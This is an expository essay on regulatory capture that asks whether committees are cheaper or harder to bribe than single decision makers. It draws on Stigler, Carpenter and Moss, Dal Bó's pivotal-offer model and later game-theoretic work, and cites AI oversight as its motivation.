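# Are Collective Oversight Bodies Easier to Capture than Individual Decision Makers?

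## What capture means, and what changes when several people decide

An oversight body is a person or group with the power to check what someone else does. A utilities commission checks an electricity company, a board of directors checks a chief executive, and an expert panel may review a drug before it can be sold. Such a body is captured when its decisions are bent towards the interest of a party it should check or be independent of. The captor is whoever attempts this, such as a regulated company, a chief executive or the politician who chooses the body's members.

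In some oversight bodies, a single decision maker holds all the power to decide. Others are committees, meaning any body of several members that decides by voting, whether it is called a board, commission or trust. A common intuition is that committees are harder to capture, because a captor has to win over several people. Whether this is true matters for the oversight of artificial intelligence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) counts AI among the fields most prone to capture, because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know more about their products than regulators do.

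### Capture and honest agreement

Much of the modern literature goes back to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as a product. Industries want to use the state's power to coerce, and they give political parties votes and money in exchange. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation and the state runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business and had not let a single new trunk airline start since the board was created in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s American states set looser weight limits for trucks where the average railway haul was long and trucks therefore threatened the railways least.

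That evidence does not fully support the thesis. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that thinly populated states would have both longer railway hauls and less danger from heavy trucks, so a legislature concerned only with the public might have set the same limits. They also note that Stigler's article never contains the phrase "regulatory capture", although almost everyone who writes about capture cites it.

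*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a stricter standard, defining capture as regulation repeatedly moving away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Carpenter and Moss say that anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that the industry acted on purpose and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Evidence that the industry had a motive or benefited from the shift is not enough.

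Much of the famous evidence for capture fails this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal railway regulator, because with age it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter is a prediction by an interested party, though generations of scholars have quoted it as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that it contains no direct evidence of what the commission later did. They are just as careful about a member of the Federal Communications Commission who cast a pivotal vote (one that would have changed the outcome had it gone the other way) in a series of industry-friendly decisions. A little over a year later, the commissioner left for a senior job at Comcast, a company the commission regulates. Carpenter and Moss write that capture is plausible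 in this case but far from proven.

This caution is needed because honest agreement with an industry can look exactly like capture from outside. When the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band in 1927, every major group, from listeners to radio manufacturers, supported the decision. Later writers attributed it to quiet pressure from established broadcasters who wanted no new competitors, but Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a close study found essentially no evidence for this. They also draw on the political scientist Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries, where a regulator may have to rely on what companies tell it. Its decisions will then tend to suit the companies even if it wants only the public good, but they may still be better than either a ban or no regulation.

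Whether a committee member has been captured depends on how they would have voted without the company's influence. A member who would have voted for the company anyway is an ally. Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases of capture. That is reasonable for a historian judging the past, but someone designing a new body has to make it withstand attempts that nobody could ever prove.

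Carpenter and Moss's definition also covers capture by interests other than industry, such as labour unions. Governments belong in it too. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that proposals for AI oversight rarely address the possibility that the regulator itself is the threat. It notes that the American government turned its AI safety institute into CAISI, a body with a different remit, and treats this as a sign that nobody can take a government's commitment to safety for granted.

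### Four ways in

The crudest way to capture an official is to pay or threaten them. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, paid Sam Randazzo $4.3 million to end what the Associated Press calls a purported consulting contract, shortly before the state's governor nominated him to chair the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio in early 2019. According to the prosecutors' statement of facts, quoted in The Vindicator's *FirstEnergy to pay $230M fine* (2021), the money was meant to further the company's interests while Randazzo was the state's top utility regulator. Randazzo maintained that he had acted lawfully in office. Although the commission was a committee, the payment at the centre of the case went to one person, its future chair.

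Within the same channel, a threat can replace a payment and cost less. Stigler remarked that large industries will devote themselves to electing "a more complaisant successor" to a politician who refuses them their privileges. If the politician believes this, the industries may never have to spend money on the election.

Appointment can influence a body before its members vote on anything. The appointing authority, meaning whoever chooses, reappoints or removes the members, can fill the body with people who need no persuading. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of American mine-safety enforcement by the political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, which found that political appointees measurably affected what the regulator did, beyond the mining industry's influence. This shows that appointments matter, but not that the agency was captured, since a newly elected government is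 entitled to change policy. Capture and legitimate policy change are hardest to tell apart when the influence comes through appointments.

Misleading information can sway even honest members. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration group that decides how much training airline pilots need. The two pilots misled the group about the speeds at which MCAS, a piece of flight-control software on the 737 MAX, could operate. The group therefore based its training decision on what the department called "incomplete and inaccurate information".

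A milder worry than lying is that companies bury regulators in technical material that only the companies can interpret. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 American consultations about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. They did not measure private meetings or the funding of research.

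The last channel is agenda control, the power to decide what a body votes on, in what order and whether at all. A captor who has it may not need to change anybody's mind. Control over which body gets to decide is closely related. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks and thrifts under their supervision. Carpenter and Moss cite this as an example of how jurisdictional boundaries can keep potentially aggressive regulators away from an industry. State officials may have remained as independent as before, but they could no longer apply their mortgage laws to those banks and thrifts.

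### What a vote among several people adds

The best-known argument for trusting groups is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a group with an odd number of members must choose between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, then the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

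If three members are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more than eight points better than a single member. With five such members, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

The theorem does not settle the question of capture, because it describes honest mistakes. Nobody aims a mistake. A captor, by contrast, looks for the members who are cheapest to reach and leaves the others alone, and may even make offers that depend on whether a vote turns out to be pivotal. The arithmetic is still a useful starting point, and it gives the simplest case for committees. Let p be the probability that the captor succeeds with any one member, independently of the others, and assume that everyone else votes against the captor. The captor then holds a majority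 of three with probability

3p² − 2p³,

which is Condorcet's formula with capture in the place of correctness. At p = 0.2 it gives 10.4%, about half the risk of relying on one person. At p = 0.6 it gives 64.8%, and the committee is the worse choice.

| Number of members | Captor holds a majority, p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% | 64.8% |
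| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 73.3% |

Adding members makes a group more likely to act as its typical member would. Capture therefore becomes less likely if the typical member would resist, and more likely if that member would give way.

The comparison also assumes that p stays the same when one post becomes three, but committee members may be easier to capture if they feel less responsible for the result, draw less public attention, or hold the post as a sideline. If sharing the decision raises each member's risk from 20% to about 29%, a committee of three is as likely to be captured as a single official with a 20% risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a larger group can also do worse than a smaller one if the newcomers are much less competent, and the same holds for resistance to capture. If an official whom a captor would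 win over 10% of the time is joined by two colleagues at 40% each, the captor gets a majority 20.8% of the time.

Honest disagreement also changes the odds. If one of three members already favours the captor's side, the captor needs only one of the other two, and at p = 0.2 the chance of getting at least one is 36%. A single decision maker who opposed the captor would give way 20% of the time. One picked at random from the same three people would side with the captor about 47% of the time, though mostly out of sincere agreement. So a divided committee can be easier to sway than an individual who opposes the captor, but still safer than an individual whose views nobody knew in advance.

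### Forcing approval and blocking it

The number of members a captor must win over generally depends on whether it wants the body to act or to do nothing, though in the cases so far it has needed a majority either way. A company that applies for a licence wants approval. The airlines that the Civil Aeronautics Board protected from newcomers wanted refusals. Much of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms weaken the rules that bind them, consists of regulators not enforcing those rules.

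Both kinds of captor are likely in AI. A developer wants a regulator to approve the release of its model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the technology also threatens established interests in health care, law, education and the media, and any of these might press a regulator to slow it down. The developer, too, wants to block a decision when the proposal is an order to stop. Which decision it needs depends on the default. If a company may go ahead unless the committee objects, the company needs only to prevent an objection.

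Raising the voting threshold, the number of votes needed to approve a proposal, makes approval harder to force but easier to block. In a committee of n members with a threshold of k, a captor with no natural allies needs k votes to force approval and n − k + 1 votes to block it. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so a committee of fixed size can't make both harder. In a committee of three that decides by majority, forcing and blocking each take two votes. If the same three must be unanimous, forcing approval takes three votes and blocking takes one. If each member is independently captured with probability p = 0.2, moving from majority rule to unanimity lowers the chance of a forced approval from 10.4% to 0.8% and raises the chance of a captured veto from 10.4% to 48.8%.

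### When one cause reaches everyone

All of these figures assume that votes are independent, which is the theorem's least realistic assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that members who never speak to each other and vote in secret can still make the same errors, because they read the same evidence and share the same training and concepts. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that votes in courtrooms and on many expert panels normally depend on a shared body of evidence, and on the truth only through that evidence. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) adds that many voters may respond at once to the same advertising campaign or opinion leader.

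*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) shows that if all members of a group always vote the same way, and each is right with probability p, the majority is also right with probability p, whatever the group's size. Similarly, a committee is no safer than one person against common-cause capture, in which all members are captured at once through something they share, such as an appointer, a funder or a source of information. If ten honest evaluators had all relied on Boeing's false account of MCAS, it would have misled them as easily as it would have misled one.

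In most real bodies, the members' risks of capture are only partly independent. Suppose each member's risk is still 20%, but half of it comes from a shared cause that has a 10% chance of capturing everyone. The rest affects members separately. The chance that the captor holds a majority of three is then about 13%, compared with 10.4% under full independence. Adding more members hardly helps, because the risk can't fall below the 10% they share. Separate sources of information or separate appointers would reduce that shared risk.

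### Cost, harm and detection

Probabilities like these are convenient for showing the logic, but nobody can observe p. Three other yardsticks are closer to what evidence can reach.

Capture cost is the least a captor must spend, in money, favours or effort, to be sure of the decision it wants. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that dividing oversight of an industry among several regulators raises this cost, because each regulator then holds only part of the information and has less to offer a captor. Moss and Carpenter contrast this with McCarty's argument that, in a very complex industry, the division may leave each regulator with too little expertise to manage alone, and so more dependent on the companies. Both arguments concern separate agencies, but they also apply to committees whose members divide up the work.

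Harm done is the damage that follows if capture succeeds. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the captured regulation than with none, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. If a rule brings benefits of 10 at a cost of 4, capture that destroys 2 of the benefits is weak, and capture that destroys 7 is strong. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare. Their evidence comes mostly from American agencies that make many decisions over many years, so a few captured decisions leave most of the value intact. A board that meets once to decide whether to dismiss a chief executive has no other decisions to make up for a captured one.

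The chance of detecting capture depends heavily on how it is done. Payments leave records, while a threat that nobody had to carry out, or an item that never reached the agenda, leaves much less to find. Randazzo resigned in November 2020, after FBI agents had searched his home and FirstEnergy had disclosed the $4.3 million. The company later accepted a $230 million penalty, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio. Even so, the courts have been slow to settle who was to blame. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reported in June that two dismissed executives faced a new indictment after a mistrial.

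Committees can make capture riskier, because a captor who approaches more people creates more witnesses. If each person approached would report it 10% of the time, independently, a captor who approaches two people has a 19% risk of exposure, and one who approaches three has a 27% risk. A captor who works through the appointing authority or a shared source of information avoids that risk, because neither route requires approaching the members.

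## Buying a committee that decides by majority

Approaching more people makes capture riskier and should also make it more expensive. If every member wants the same sum for a vote, a committee of three should cost twice as much as a single decision maker, because the captor needs two votes. But this assumes that each member's price doesn't depend on what the others do, and in a committee it often does. A member who expects the captor to win anyway loses little by voting the captor's way, and the captor can use this to lower the price.

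### Three neighbours and a developer

*Bribing Voters* (Ernesto Dal Bó, 2000) gives the example of three neighbours who own a green space together. A developer wants to buy it for very little and cover it with houses. The sale needs two yes votes out of three, and if it goes through, each neighbour loses θ, however they voted. Suppose θ is $50,000 and the developer would gain $120,000. If the developer offered nothing for their votes, all three neighbours would vote no.

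The developer then makes each neighbour a pivotal offer, which is a promise to pay slightly more than θ for a yes vote, but only if that vote decides the outcome. The table shows the result for one neighbour, depending on how the other two vote, where ε is the small amount by which the promise exceeds θ.

| This neighbour's choice | Both others vote no | The others split | Both others vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
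| Vote no | 0 | 0 | −θ |
| Vote yes, without any offer | 0 | −θ | −θ |
| Vote yes, with a pivotal offer | 0 | ε | −θ |
| Vote yes, with a pivotal offer of θ plus a penny for any yes vote | a penny | a penny | −θ plus a penny |

This neighbour's vote changes the outcome only when the other two split. If they both vote no, the sale fails anyway, and if they both vote yes, it succeeds and the neighbour suffers the loss either way. When they split, the developer more than makes up for the loss if the neighbour votes yes. Voting yes is therefore slightly better than voting no when the others split and never worse, so game theorists call it a weakly dominant strategy.

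All three neighbours can reason this way, so all three vote yes. No vote is then pivotal, because two would have been enough. The developer keeps every promise, pays nothing and gets the land, while the neighbours lose $150,000 between them. If one neighbour had decided alone, that vote would always have been pivotal, and the developer would have had to pay at least θ, or $50,000.

This result holds for any committee size and any voting threshold short of unanimity. The captor only has to make the offer to one more member than the threshold requires. In a committee of nine that decides by majority, that means six people.

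Because voting yes is only weakly dominant, all three neighbours might still refuse. If each is certain that both others will vote no, a yes vote gains nothing. A later version of the paper, Dal Bó (2004), solves this by adding the penny in the table's last row, which makes voting yes better by exactly one penny in every column. Agreeing beforehand to vote no doesn't help the neighbours, because each still does better by breaking the agreement. The developer pays three pennies in total.

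Dal Bó points out that, for the same reason, a president who threatens to dismiss a whole committee if it approves a bad project does nothing to prevent capture, because a member's vote affects whether they keep their job only if it is pivotal. By contrast, if a regulator who decides alone faces the same threat and the job is worth θ to them, a company has to pay at least θ to get a bad project through.

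### What the free purchase depends on

To pay nothing, a captor has to see how everyone voted, so it can tell whose vote was pivotal, and tie each payment to the whole pattern of votes. Dal Bó (2007), the published version of the paper, identifies the ability to reward pivotal votes differently as a key condition. If the developer can only promise a fixed sum for a yes vote, or a sum payable when the sale goes through, its cost in the example rises from nothing to 2θ. The committee is then twice as expensive as the single owner, as intuition suggests. Secret ballots have this effect, and a unanimity rule protects the committee even more because it makes every yes vote pivotal.

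The members must also believe the offers. If exactly two neighbours voted yes, the developer would owe them a little over $100,000 in total. Suppose all offers are public and nobody believes promises that add up to more than the developer's gain. Dal Bó shows that the developer can still buy the committee for next to nothing if that gain exceeds the combined losses of at least one pair of members. Here $120,000 is enough. A captor that could afford to buy a majority outright therefore doesn't have to. It benefits from looking rich, whereas most buyers prefer to hide how much they can pay. It also doesn't need to know exactly what each member would lose. If it knows the most that anyone could lose, it can promise everyone that much and still pay nothing.

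Software can make such promises binding. Vitalik Buterin, one of the founders of the Ethereum blockchain, described a similar scheme in the Ethereum Blog's *p epsilon attack* (2015). Users vote on whether some fact is true, and an attacker promises to pay those who vote for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses. Everyone then has a reason to vote for it, so it wins and the attacker owes nothing. *The P + epsilon Attack*, a short summary, notes that smart contracts (programs that carry out payments automatically) let an attacker commit to such an offer in advance. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) applies similar reasoning to miners, who run the computers that keep a blockchain's records. When every miner is small, each has little to lose by joining an attack, because most of the harm falls on others. These attacks are theoretical, but they answer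 the objection that nobody could make a pivotal offer credible.

The most important assumption is that members care only about the outcome. Many people would give up a penny to avoid voting for something they think wrong. Suppose that voting yes costs each member a further amount η whether or not the proposal passes, because of conscience, reputation or the risk of losing an election. The captor must now pay for that personal cost even when the vote is not pivotal. Dal Bó finds that capturing the committee of three costs whichever is less of

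3η and 2(θ + η).

With θ at $50,000 and η at $5,000, the three votes cost $15,000 in total. A single decision maker with the same two costs would want θ + η, or $55,000. If η is $40,000 and θ is still $50,000, the committee costs $120,000 and the single decision maker $90,000. The two prices are equal when η is half of θ.

The larger the committee, the lower η must be for the committee to be cheaper to buy than one person. With a voting threshold of m, the captor can pay m + 1 members their personal cost, so the committee is cheaper only if η is below θ/m. Under majority voting, that limit is a third of θ for a committee of five and a fifth for a committee of nine. The theoretical case against committees thus depends on members minding the result much more than having voted for it. This also suggests a way to repair the president's threat. A penalty for each member who votes for a bad project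 raises η, which protects a committee in a way that dismissing everybody does not.

Members could also create such a penalty themselves. In Dal Bó's scheme, they agree in advance that everyone who votes no will receive a payment from each colleague. If a lone yes vote would cost a neighbour $40,000 under this agreement, buying all three votes costs the developer $120,000, its entire gain. But the neighbours need enough money to make the payments and somebody to enforce them. Political parties may be able to discipline their members this way, while a board of part-time directors or a panel of experts would find it much harder.

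### Cheap bribes without clever offers

*Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1994) reaches a similar conclusion for ordinary bribes. It tries to explain why legislators often sell favours for a tiny fraction of what the favours are worth. In the 1790s, for example, Georgia legislators took bribes of about $1,000 each to sell 35 million acres of state land far below the market price. All but two of those involved lost their seats at the next election, so the bribes probably did not even make up for that loss.

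Their example compares an autocrat with a legislature of five. The autocrat would lose 50 in support by passing a statute, so a lobbyist who values it at 14 can't buy it, and one who values it at 80 must pay at least 50. In the legislature, each member loses 10 if the statute passes, also 50 in total, and a member who votes yes on a statute that fails loses 5. If the lobbyist values the statute at 14, two outcomes are stable. In one, everyone expects the others to refuse, so each member would need 5 to vote yes. Three votes would take 15, which is more than the lobbyist will pay, and everyone refuses. In the other, everyone expects the others to accept. Each member then expects to lose 10 regardless of their own vote, so a very small payment is enough to get them to vote yes.

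Rasmusen and Ramseyer therefore argue that legislators may refuse to sell a statute or may sell it cheaply, but won't sell it for a high price. The lobbyist's main task is to make legislators expect the lobbyist to win. They predict that groups will grant more such favours than individuals, and that larger legislatures will take smaller bribes because larger groups find it harder to coordinate. They acknowledge that other research predicts the opposite, since buying a larger group takes more effort.

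They go further for the lobbyist who values the statute at 80, and conclude that it must pass for next to nothing. Their reason is that the lobbyist could afford to offer three members 5 each, and so could break any expectation of failure. This doesn't quite follow. If two members have accepted slightly more than 5 and the other three refuse, any of the three who switched would make the statute pass and lose 10. They therefore have good reason to keep refusing, and the statute fails. To be sure of winning with a fixed price per vote, the lobbyist would have to offer three members a little over 10 each, or about 30 in all. That is still less than the autocrat's 50, but it is not a trivial amount.

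So in this account, the cheapest bribes work only when members can't reassure one another. Legislators who can talk, or who follow a party leader, may jointly refuse. Dal Bó's pivotal offers, by contrast, work even on people who have promised each other to vote no. The historical cases don't show which explanation is right, because prices would also be low if legislators competed for the lobbyist's money, or if the lobbyist could make take-it-or-leave-it offers.

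### Ordinary offers to members who can coordinate

*Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) removes both of these advantages. The captor can only offer a fixed sum for a yes vote, whatever the others do. If several outcomes are stable, the members settle on the one in which the proposal is least likely to pass. The members are still uncertain about one another, because each knows only their own loss if the proposal passes. These losses are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The captor wants to be certain of success.

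On a committee with three members and a threshold of two, a captor that makes offers to only two members needs both to accept, and each is pivotal whenever the other accepts. A member whose loss happens to be close to 1 will refuse anything less, so the captor must offer 1 to each, at a total cost of 2.

Now suppose it offers the same sum b to all three. Members will accept if their loss is below some cutoff v and refuse if it is above. Since losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each of the other two votes yes with probability v. A member is pivotal when exactly one of them does, which has probability 2v(1 − v). Voting yes therefore costs a member at the cutoff, on average,

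v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v).

The cutoff is stable only if this expected loss equals the bribe b. The loss peaks at 8/27, or about 0.296, when v = 2/3. If the captor offers slightly more than that, no cutoff below 1 is stable, and every member accepts, however large their loss. Three such bribes total about 8/9, or 0.89, so buying the third vote, which the captor doesn't need, cuts the bill by more than half.

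If each member is offered 0.30, anyone who would lose less than that accepts, no matter what the others do. No member can then count on a particular colleague to refuse, and the chance of being pivotal is at most 70%. Anyone who would lose less than 0.43 therefore also accepts, because 70% of 0.43 is about 0.30. This makes refusals rarer still, which leads members with larger losses to accept, until everyone does.

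The table applies Louis-Sidois and Musolff's formulas to several committee sizes and adds a row for a single decision maker, a comparison they do not make. One person with the same range of possible losses is always pivotal, so a captor who wants to be certain of success must offer 1.

| Members | Votes needed | Cost if the captor buys only the votes needed | Lowest cost, members vote at once | Lowest cost, members vote in turn |
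|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.04 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 1.30 | 1.80 |
| 101 | 51 | 51 | 4.04 | 1.98 |

When members vote at the same time, a committee of three is 11% cheaper to capture than one person, and a committee of five is slightly more expensive than one person. The saving at three is too small to support a strong conclusion, because offering the same 0.89 to a single decision maker would succeed 89% of the time. The more robust finding is that cost rises much more slowly than the number of votes the captor must win. A committee of nine requires five votes but costs only 30% more than one person.

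This depends on members not knowing how much the others would lose. Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that if all three members are known to lose exactly 1/2, they can defeat three small bribes, because one member takes the money and the other two, each now pivotal, refuse. The cheapest way to be sure of buying the committee is to pay two members 1/2 each, for a total of 1, while a single person with the same known loss would cost 1/2. A committee can thus cost twice as much as an individual when its members know each other's losses, but may cost no more when they are guessing.

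Members' uncertainty also determines how many of them the captor should bribe. With a threshold of m, the cheapest plan requires at least 3m/2 − 1 bribes, or bribing everyone if the committee is smaller than that. For large committees, this is about 50% more than the number of votes required. A captor who needs 51 votes out of 101 would bribe at least 76 members. Each extra bribe makes the other members less likely to be pivotal, which lowers the bribes they will accept. The captor adds bribes until this saving no longer covers the additional payment. The more the members' losses vary, the more members the captor bribes, and with losses spread evenly between 0 and 1 the captor bribes everyone.

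A lopsided vote is therefore poor evidence that a committee is independent. In both of these models the captor prefers a comfortable majority to a narrow win, and in Dal Bó's it can buy the committee for free only if it has at least one spare vote.

Enlarging a committee while requiring the same proportion of votes makes capture more expensive, but less than proportionally. Going from two votes out of three to four out of six raises the cost from 0.89 to 1.32, which is less than double. Raising only the threshold has a larger effect if the threshold is already above half. In a committee of five, raising it from three votes to four increases the cost from 1.04 to 1.64. Adding members without raising the threshold makes capture cheaper. With two votes required, going from three members to five lowers the cost from 0.89 to 0.69.

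When members vote one after another and know the earlier votes, the lowest cost of buying a committee of n members is n/(n − m + 1), again with losses spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first m − 1 voters can take the money and rely on later voters to reject the proposal. This makes little difference in small committees, where voting in turn is safer than voting simultaneously. Under simple majority rule, voting in turn is safer for odd-sized committees of up to 21 members. In larger committees, so many early voters rely on later ones that a committee voting in turn becomes cheaper to buy, and its cost stays below 2 however many members it has.

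Secrecy works against this kind of captor. If it makes its offers privately, nobody can verify that it has bought spare votes, and it has a strong incentive to lie about having done so. Members will then assume that they may be pivotal, so the captor must again pay two people 1 each. Laws that force bribers to act in secret may therefore make bribery more expensive as well as riskier. Pivotal offers still work in secret, because they give each member a reason to vote yes without knowing what the others have been offered.

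The same calculations apply to threats, which cost the captor nothing if every member gives in. Louis-Sidois and Musolff note that the figures then represent the resources the captor must hold in reserve to punish members who vote no. A chief executive who can block directors' reappointment may be in this position.

### Favours to directors and experts

Few captors offer written contracts that pay for pivotal votes. Louis-Sidois and Musolff describe a more ordinary case, in which a chief executive wants the board's approval and can win over directors with small favours if they expect the proposal to pass anyway. They also mention expert committees, such as those that advise the US Food and Drug Administration.

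Companies do their directors favours. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Granting Favors* (2025) describes research on companies' donations to nonprofits connected with their own directors. Among companies that made such donations through undisclosed channels, the average grant was $230,000. The New York Stock Exchange requires companies to disclose grants to independent directors' nonprofits above a certain size, but only 2% of these grants were large enough.

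Cai, Xu and Yang (2021) found in *Paying by Donating* that chief executives, whom boards are supposed to check, earned on average 9.4% more at companies that gave to independent directors' charities than at other companies. The difference was much larger when the donations involved the chair of the pay committee or a large share of its members. This is consistent with the donations buying votes on pay, but the correlation can't rule out that companies with friendly boards tend both to pay well and to support their directors' causes.

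Even if the favours do influence directors, they differ from the offers in the models because a donation usually arrives before the vote, and the charity keeps it whatever the director decides. An experiment in *Bribery* (Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen, 2016) suggests that this difference matters. Two participants competed for a prize and could bribe the referee who picked the winner. The bribes distorted referees' judgement when they could keep only the winner's bribe, but not when they could keep both bribes whoever won. A single unconditional gift may therefore have little influence. A yearly donation, a consulting contract up for renewal or a board seat that depends on the chief executive's goodwill is closer to a conditional offer, because a director who votes against the chief executive's wishes can lose it later.

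Undisclosed favours also lack the publicity that makes ordinary offers cheap. A director who doesn't know that colleagues have received donations has no reason to think the vote is already lost. The model better fits fees and perks that everyone on the board receives and knows the others receive.

How much members care about their own vote probably varies more between bodies than any of the factors above. A scientist who votes in public for a bad drug risks their professional reputation, so η is high and the earlier calculation favours a committee. Directors who approve a pay rise in a closed meeting risk much less. They may also lose little if the decision is bad, in which case a single director would be cheap to bribe too.

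Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people take bribes even though their group suffers for it. In *The Tragedy of Corruption*, Chen, Jiang and Villeval (2016) had participants play officials who could accept bribes from firms. If enough of them accepted, the group risked collective failure. Honest officials disappeared over time. Making the groups smaller and collective failure more likely reduced corruption but didn't end it. Because the two changes were made together, the result doesn't show how much group size alone mattered.

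Real captors also have a reason to avoid the broad coalitions that are optimal in these models, because every extra member they approach is another possible witness, and they may worry more about prison than about the price of a vote. The best-documented cases do seem to involve fewer members and larger payments. FirstEnergy paid $4.3 million to one future commission chair. In the 1930s, as Rasmusen and Ramseyer recount, a partner at the law firm representing the American Tobacco Company lent $250,000 to Judge Manton, the only one of three judges on a panel who took bribes. Some of Manton's cases ended in unanimous decisions, so the bribes may have been unnecessary. But the documented cases may not be representative, because a pivotal offer that succeeds leaves no payment for investigators to find.

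## Committees that must be unanimous or vote in secret

A captor can't buy a committee for free if approval requires every member's vote, or if the captor can't see how each member voted. An appointing authority might therefore require unanimity, hide the votes, or even hide who the members are. All of these make it harder to force an approval, but some make it easier to block one.

### A committee that exists only to be expensive

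Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, ask how many members a committee needs if the extra members serve only to deter bribery. A company submits a project whose value to the public, s, is equally likely to lie anywhere between −S and S. Every expert learns s exactly and at no cost, so one honest expert would be enough to judge the project. The company, which is the captor, gains v if the committee approves the project and doesn't know s when it offers bribes.

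If an expert will receive a bribe b upon approval, the expert values approval at s + αb, where α is the expert's corruptibility. An expert with α = 0 ignores the bribe, while one with α = 1 gives a dollar of bribe the same weight as a dollar of harm to the public. Each expert knows their own α, but the captor knows only the distribution of α among experts, which has mean μ.

An expert deciding alone and without a bribe approves whenever s is above zero, which is half the time. A bribe of b also gets approval for some harmful projects, those with s above −αb. As long as the bribe is small, it raises the chance of approval to (S + μb)/2S, so the captor's expected profit is

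(S + μb)/2S × (v − b).

Raising b slightly above zero increases this profit if μv > S, so a single expert is safe only if μ ≤ S/v.

In a committee of n that must be unanimous, the project passes only if the least corruptible member accepts it. Let μₙ be the average corruptibility of the least corruptible of n randomly chosen experts. The captor has to pay n bribes, but its chance of success depends on this one person, so its profit becomes (S + μₙb)/2S × (v − nb). Bribery doesn't pay if

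μₙ/n ≤ S/v.

A larger committee makes the left side smaller in two ways. The captor has more people to pay, which Name-Correa and Yildirim call the size effect. The group is also more likely to include someone who is hard to corrupt, so μₙ falls. They call this the composition effect.

Suppose S is $100,000, v is $900,000 and μ is 1, so that μv/S = 9. If every expert has the same α, there is no composition effect, and it takes nine members to deter the captor. If α instead follows an exponential distribution, in which most people are less corruptible than average and a few are far more corruptible, then μₙ = 1/n. The condition becomes 1/n² ≤ 1/9, so three members are enough.

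The same formulas show what a captor would do to smaller committees of identical members.

| Members, all of whom must approve | Captor's best bribe per member | Total | Share of harmful projects approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 100% |
| 3 | $100,000 | $300,000 | 100% |
| 5 | $40,000 | $200,000 | 40% |
| 7 | about $14,300 | $100,000 | 14% |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Replacing one expert with three identical ones triples what a captor must pay, from $100,000 to $300,000, but doesn't protect the public, because the captor still profits from a project worth $900,000. If the experts' corruptibility instead varies and follows an exponential distribution, a single expert would approve about 67% of harmful projects, two would approve about 36%, and three would approve none.

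The composition effect works only if members differ for independent reasons. If they are all corruptible because they depend on the same funder, μₙ hardly falls as the committee grows, and the appointing authority again needs about nine members. The authority also has to estimate μ, which nobody can observe.

Under several changes to the model, the committee needs more members. If two companies compete for one approval, the number of identical members needed rises from nine to 12, and with five companies it rises to 24. The winning project is also likely to be better, since there are more to choose from. A captor that knows its own project is bad is harder to deter than one that doesn't, because it can save its bribes for when it needs them.

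If members have to work to learn s, only one will make the effort, and the others will vote yes and leave the decision to that colleague. Name-Correa and Yildirim find that the uninformed members are still useful, because the captor can't tell which member to bribe and has to pay everyone. But the uninformed members don't add a composition effect, so even in the exponential example the committee needs nine members instead of three.

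### Hidden members, written reasons and threats

If the captor doesn't know who is on the committee, it may have to bribe everyone who could be. In the example, if nine experts are qualified, a single anonymous expert is enough, because the captor would have to pay all nine to be sure of reaching the right one.

Once secrecy has discouraged bribery, the appointing authority is tempted to save money by shrinking the committee, and a captor that expects this will start bribing again. Name-Correa and Yildirim propose announcing the committee's size but not its members. In the exponential example with a pool of five, two unnamed members deter the captor, whereas a committee with published names needs three. They compare their proposal with Olympic figure skating and boxing, where a computer picks at random which judges' marks will count.

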